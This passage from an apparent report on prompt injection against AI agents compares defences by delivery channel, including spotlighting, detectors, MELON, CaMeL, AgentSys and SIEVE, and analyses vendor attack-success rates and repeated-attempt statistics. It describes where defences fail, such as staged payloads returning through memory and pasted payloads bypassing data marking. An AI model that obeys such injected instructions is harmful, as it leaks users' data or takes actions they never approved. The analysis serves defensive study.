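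The comparison is much less useful for predicting whether an attack will succeed. An ordinary program performs the same steps each time under the same conditions, but a model may follow a stored instruction in one run and ignore it in another. *The Promptware Kill Chain* acknowledges this difference, but its count of stages doesn't reflect it. A five-stage attack isn't necessarily more dangerous than a two-stage one, because each additional stage can fail. The memory experiments are more informative because they show that success depends heavily on whether the user's next request concerns the right subject.

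Some malicious skills have no close parallel in older malware. Guo and colleagues found a small group of skills that attacked the agent's own controls, such as its identity, how its sessions start and end, or which of its instructions take priority. Such a skill may install nothing on the computer, so an investigator looking for ordinary malware could find no trace of it.

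## Tests of defences for each channel

A defence can make an agent less likely to encounter an injection, to follow it, or to have the permissions needed to cause the harm. In the table, "yes" means that a defence applies to a channel, not that it stops every attack there.

| Defence | Passive retrieval | Active delivery | User-driven delivery | Staged payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking and source checks | Yes | Only if the assistant searches the mailbox | No | Only if they also cover the second source |
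| Removing hidden text | Hidden text only | Hidden text only | Only if the product cleans pasted text and uploads | Misses a visible first part |
| Mail filters | No | Yes | Only if the lure comes by email | Only a part sent by email |
| Marking untrusted text | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the mark survives storage in memory |
| Detectors | Yes | Yes | Only if they check the user's messages | Can miss a short or encoded first part |
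| Training the model | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Yes, unless a part returns as trusted text |
| Limits on permissions and links | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confirmation by the user | Yes | Yes | Weakly, because the user already trusts the text | Yes, if it comes before the harmful action |
| Separating planning from data | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless a part enters the trusted instructions |

### Keeping the text out

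A company can let its agent open only approved sites, or rank established sources above unknown ones. This would exclude many of the pages in Khodayari and colleagues' scan, which found fewer injections on the most popular domains, but not an injection in a comment on a popular forum. An agent restricted to approved sites is also little use for finding a new supplier. In document collections, paraphrasing and perplexity filters add some protection, but attackers who expect them can adapt.

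Removing text that a person couldn't see has little downside for the user, but it misses visible instructions, which were common in Unit 42's data. The software has to remove the hidden text before it converts the page to plain text, because conversion discards the styling that hides it.

Mail filters can also judge a message by its sender and links. Sublime and Microsoft caught phishing emails with invisible text this way. These checks are weaker against a message from a reputable domain, such as Barracuda's October sample.

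### Marking and checking what the model reads

The software can mark outside text once it is in the context. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called spotlighting, which puts delimiters around untrusted text or encodes it so that the model can recognise it as data. The model may still disregard the mark. Spotlighting also doesn't protect against injections in pasted text, which arrives inside the user's own message. And if an assistant saves a claim from a marked document to its memory, the claim may return in a later session without the mark.

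A detector is usually a separate model that flags or removes instructions in outside text. Wen and colleagues point out that attackers can evade detectors and that false alarms remove useful material, such as a customer's genuine request for an invoice.

MELON, a 2025 defence, checks the agent's behaviour instead of the wording of the outside text. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked. If the agent still makes similar tool calls, the outside text is probably steering it. The second run takes extra time and costs money. The method also doesn't suit user-driven delivery, because masking the request also masks any payload pasted into it.

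Anthropic tested Claude as a browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. On Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones, so the older safeguards had almost no effect.

*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a page that reproduces later Anthropic figures, gives browser attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 of 80.41% without safeguards and 7.43% with them. The 80.41% appears to be the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked, whereas the 8.0% for Opus 4.5 is a share of attacks, so the difference doesn't mean that the newer model was ten times weaker. On the same measure as Opus 4.6, attackers succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview in one of 148 cases without safeguards and in none with them.

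### Training models and testing them on recorded attacks

Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions in outside text. Methods such as StruQ and SecAlign use training examples with one slot for the user's request and another for data. Some of the data contains instructions, and the model learns to follow only the request. User-driven injections arrive in the request slot, which the model learns to obey, so this training offers little protection against them.

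Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives detailed results for coding, tool use, browsing and graphical computer use, in which the agent operates programs through a screen. It has no separate category for email. The security company Gray Swan ran one of the tests, using 1,804 attacks from its public contests in 37 scenarios. The attacks were attempts to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing data or making a payment.

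An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with 10 and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 4.1% for graphical computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. Most models from other developers had 15-attempt rates between 24% and 53%, and the lowest rate among them was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The comparison isn't entirely even. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection detectors, but with classifiers that pass some requests about cybersecurity and biology to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 handled about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs, although attacks succeeded at about the same low rate on both models. Other developers' models ran on their public services, which may include safeguards. Anthropic also reports results only for models that contestants hadn't attacked directly, because attacks tailored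 to a model make it look worse.

Fixed tests overstate how well defences work against attackers who adapt. Even adding new attacks to a fixed test can change the result a lot. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Claude Opus 5 had a 15-attempt attack success rate of 2.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark. The rate was 4.8% in the September system card, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added. These additions probably explain most of the rise, though the fallback to an older model was also new.

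The Decoder's headline refers to another result, in which no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. The true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, since at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). For its September browser tests, Anthropic reused attacks developed on Claude Opus 4.7, and they still worked on newer models that had no additional safeguards.

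PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, gives another reason to be cautious about attack success rates of zero. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has an interest in finding failures, but one successful attack is enough to show that the model isn't immune.

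### Testing with an attacker that learns

Anthropic's coding test used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Gray Swan trained it on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. The table gives results for models that reasoned before answering, with and without Anthropic's injection detector.

| Model | Successful attempts, no detector (%) | Successful attempts, with detector (%) | Scenarios broken, no detector | Scenarios broken, with detector |
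|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26 | 2.05 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70 | 2.42 | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68 | 0.39 | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 resisted the recorded attacks better than Opus 5 but did worse against Shade, so a buyer could reach opposite conclusions from two tests in the same document. Shade had practised on these exact scenarios, which a real attacker usually can't do, but it couldn't adjust to the newer models.

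The detector reduced successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by 78%, but the number of scenarios broken by only 42%. An attacker who wants one company's data needs only one success, so the number of scenarios broken is the better measure of the risk from such an attacker.

Wen and colleagues argue that models become more susceptible to injection as they get better at following instructions. The Shade results fit this, since Fable 5.1 is more capable than Sonnet 5 and was much easier to attack. The browser results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview show the opposite pattern. Training and safeguards evidently matter enough that capability alone doesn't predict a model's resistance.

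Later Claude models seem to have kept most of these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but was more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the small Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly in graphical computer use. Screens may be difficult because a screenshot shows trusted buttons and untrusted text in one image, with no labels to separate them.

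### How a low rate grows over repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates that can be compared with this formula. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63% with 100. Independence would predict

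1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38%

1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The formula is nearly right for 10 attempts, but its estimate for 100 is far too high, probably mainly because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never work in half of the scenarios and work 10% of the time in the other half. The average rate is 5%. If every attempt independently had that chance, attacks would succeed in over 99% of scenarios after 100 attempts. The real figure would be about 50%, because further attempts would still fail in the resistant half.

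Other tests also show that repeated attacks succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts were independent, the rate without safeguards would have passed 85% after ten. In the Shade test, 200 independent attempts per scenario, each with a 2.05% chance of success, would have broken 39 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacks broke 18.

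The assumption that attempts are independent can be hard to test when success rates are very low. Gray Swan recorded five successes in 7,124 runs on Fable 5.1, and the reported rise in the success rate from one attempt to 15 is almost exactly what we would expect if attempts were independent. Five successes are too few to show whether that would continue for 100 or 1,000 attempts.

Assuming that attempts are independent can also understate the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance next time. When an attacker sends one email to 1,000 people who use the same assistant, the text and model are identical, so an email that gets past one person's assistant will probably get past many others.

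Anthropic notes that real attackers usually can't practise on the target's own system and that repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. That risk rises less with web pages than with email, because each agent that opens a planted page gives the attacker another attempt without a new message to detect.

### Limiting and checking actions

Limits on an agent's actions don't depend on detecting the payload, so they cover all four channels. An agent that can't read a credentials file can't leak it, whether the instruction came from a web page or from a prompt the user pasted. Limits don't prevent harm through actions the job requires, such as writing a misleading summary or making a payment that looks legitimate.

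According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Claude Code's isolation restricts the agent's file access and network connections. The surrounding software enforces these limits, so they hold even if the model follows an injection. Blocking outgoing links and images closes another route for leaking data, but the block has to cover trusted services that can pass data on. EchoLeak sent data through a Microsoft Teams service, and the attack on Superhuman used Google Forms.

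Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. Claude Code's auto mode combines such a classifier with a detector that inspects incoming text, so an attack has to get past both. If each missed 20% of attacks, and the misses were independent, only 4% would succeed. But an attack that looks like an ordinary part of the task might get past both, so the combined miss rate could be closer to 20%.

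Asking the user to confirm an action is simple and works best for rare actions with obvious consequences. Frequent requests tire people, and Exame reports Anthropic's view that clear limits on file and network access reduce the need for them. The request also has to show the relevant details. "Send email?" won't help a user who expected the agent to send an email but doesn't know that the attacker has changed the recipient. In user-driven delivery, the attacker has already deceived the person who approves the action.

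### Planning without reading untrusted text

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, sets the agent's steps before outside text can influence them. One model plans the steps, and another reads untrusted material. If a user asks an agent to find the delivery date in a supplier's latest email and send it to a colleague, Anna, the first model plans both steps before the second reads the email.

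1. The planning model receives the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program to find the email, extract the date, look up Anna's address and send her the date.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The software passes the email to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return a value of the requested type, in this case a date.
4. The software keeps a record of where each value came from. Before sending anything, it checks a security policy, for example on whether data from this mailbox may go to Anna.
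5. If the policy permits it, the software sends the date. If not, it blocks the action or asks the user.

If the supplier's email also contains an instruction to forward every invoice to a stranger, the reading model has no tool for forwarding them, and the program has no forwarding step. The attacker can still supply a false date. If the user had asked the agent to reply to an address given in the email, the attacker could supply that address too, so the design needs the policy check as well as the separation.

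CaMeL doesn't protect against a payload that the user pastes into the request, because it treats the request as trusted. It also works poorly for requests such as "do what the supplier asks", where the steps depend on an email that the planning model can't read. Wen and colleagues object that this kind of separation often secures agents by making them too rigid for tasks that change partway through.

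AgentSys is designed to keep more flexibility. The main agent starts a separate worker for each tool call, which reads the full result and returns only values that fit a fixed format. The main agent can then choose its next step without reading the raw text. A free-text field could still pass an instruction to the main agent, so AgentSys also checks some of the workers' actions and cleans suspicious content.

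On AgentDojo, attacks against AgentSys succeeded 2.19% of the time with isolation alone and 0.78% with the additional checks. On the ASB benchmark, the rate for the full system was 4.25%. When there was no attack, AgentSys completed 64.36% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 63.54% for the same agent without a defence, so the design did not measurably reduce task completion.

Wen and colleagues argue that isolation helps because an injection in an ordinary agent's context can influence the model at every later step. In their undefended tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when the payload was in the first result and 15.38% when it was in the second. But in tasks with three calls, the rates were 40.26% and 35.00%, so the advantage of an early payload may depend heavily on the task.

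SIEVE, a defence by Liang and colleagues, lets the agent depart from the plan but checks each departure. It turns the user's request into a graph of expected tool calls and records where each detail should come from. If the user asks to transfer $50, the amount must be 50. Actions that match the graph run immediately. For the rest, SIEVE calculates a score from 0 to 1. It approves the action at 0.8 or above, blocks it at 0.5 or below, and asks the user if the score falls in between.

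Without attacks, SIEVE completed 87.63% of tasks on AgentDojo and 97.5% on AgentLure. These rates aren't directly comparable with AgentSys's, because the underlying models differ. The tests used a simulated user to answer SIEVE's questions, but a real user might get tired or click "approve" out of habit. Another possible weakness is that 70% of the score comes from a language model's judgement of whether the action is necessary. That model receives the task history, which can include the attacker's text.

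The figures for both designs come from the teams that built them. An independent team might choose tasks that suit the designs less well, or spend longer adapting its attacks. The drop in completed tasks could also be larger in offices where people often ask an agent to "deal with" an email and leave the details to it.

### Google Workspace's layers

Most commercial products combine several of these methods. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, April 2026) describes how Google protects Gemini in products such as Gmail and Docs. It covers three kinds of protection around the model, as well as training the model itself.

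Google uses three kinds of protection: fixed rules, trained detectors, and language models instructed to look for attacks. The fixed rules require confirmation for some actions, sanitise web addresses and restrict which tools the agent can use in sequence. A sequence rule could, for example, stop an agent from sending email immediately after it reads a message from a stranger. When someone reports a new attack, Google can change these rules through a central settings system faster than it could retrain a model.

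Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated tools, outside researchers and public reports. Its staff reproduce each attack and add it to a catalogue, and another system generates variants of it. Google trains its detectors on some variants and tests them on others. It also trains Gemini to ignore embedded instructions. To measure the effect of a new defence, Google simulates attacks on whole Workspace products with and without it.

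This is a sound way to test a defence because it includes the steps before and after the model reads the text. Gavish reports that training has lowered attack success without making Gemini less efficient at routine work, but gives no rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer contributes. Tests on variants of known attacks also can't show whether a defence would stop a new method, and the same limit applies to Yin and colleagues' detector for edited product listings.

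The layers cover web pages, shared documents and email fairly well. Gavish's article is about indirect injection and doesn't discuss prompts that users are tricked into pasting. The rules on web addresses and tool sequences would apply to those prompts, but a detector that checks only outside content would not check them.

### Filter at the entrance or restrict the actions

Security specialists disagree about which defences deserve the most effort. Some favour filters and training, which aim to stop the model from reading or following the payload. Others assume that some payloads will get through and focus on limiting what the agent can do afterwards.

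One argument for relying on filters and training rather than restricting tools is that people want agents that can act on what they read, and every restriction blocks some legitimate work. Tool restrictions also don't prevent harms that involve no forbidden action, such as misleading summaries. Training has produced large gains. Anthropic found that Opus 5's biggest safety improvements over Opus 4.8 were in resisting injections during coding, computer use and browsing.

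The case for restrictions is that even a low success rate is a problem when attackers can keep trying. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Shade succeeded in 18 of 40 coding scenarios on Fable 5.1 even with a detector. A limit on network access works just as well however an attacker words the injection, and it also covers text that the user pastes.

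Chu argued on theoretical grounds against relying on any single control, because a control on one part of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another part. A mail filter, for example, can't protect an agent from a poisoned add-on. The argument concerns only detection, so it doesn't rule out a network block that stops the harm without detecting anything. Chu also divided attacks into 28 combinations of target and timing and found no published defence for seven of them, including attacks through the add-on ecosystem that persist across sessions. Three of the seven already had documented attacks.

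The choice between restricting an agent and relying on filters and training depends on what the agent can do. An agent that only reads public pages and writes summaries has little to restrict, so filters and training must provide most of the protection. If an agent can make payments or send private files, published attack success rates are too high to rely on filters and training alone. Agents that need both private data and open network access for their ordinary work are the hardest to protect, because strict limits would stop them from doing that work.
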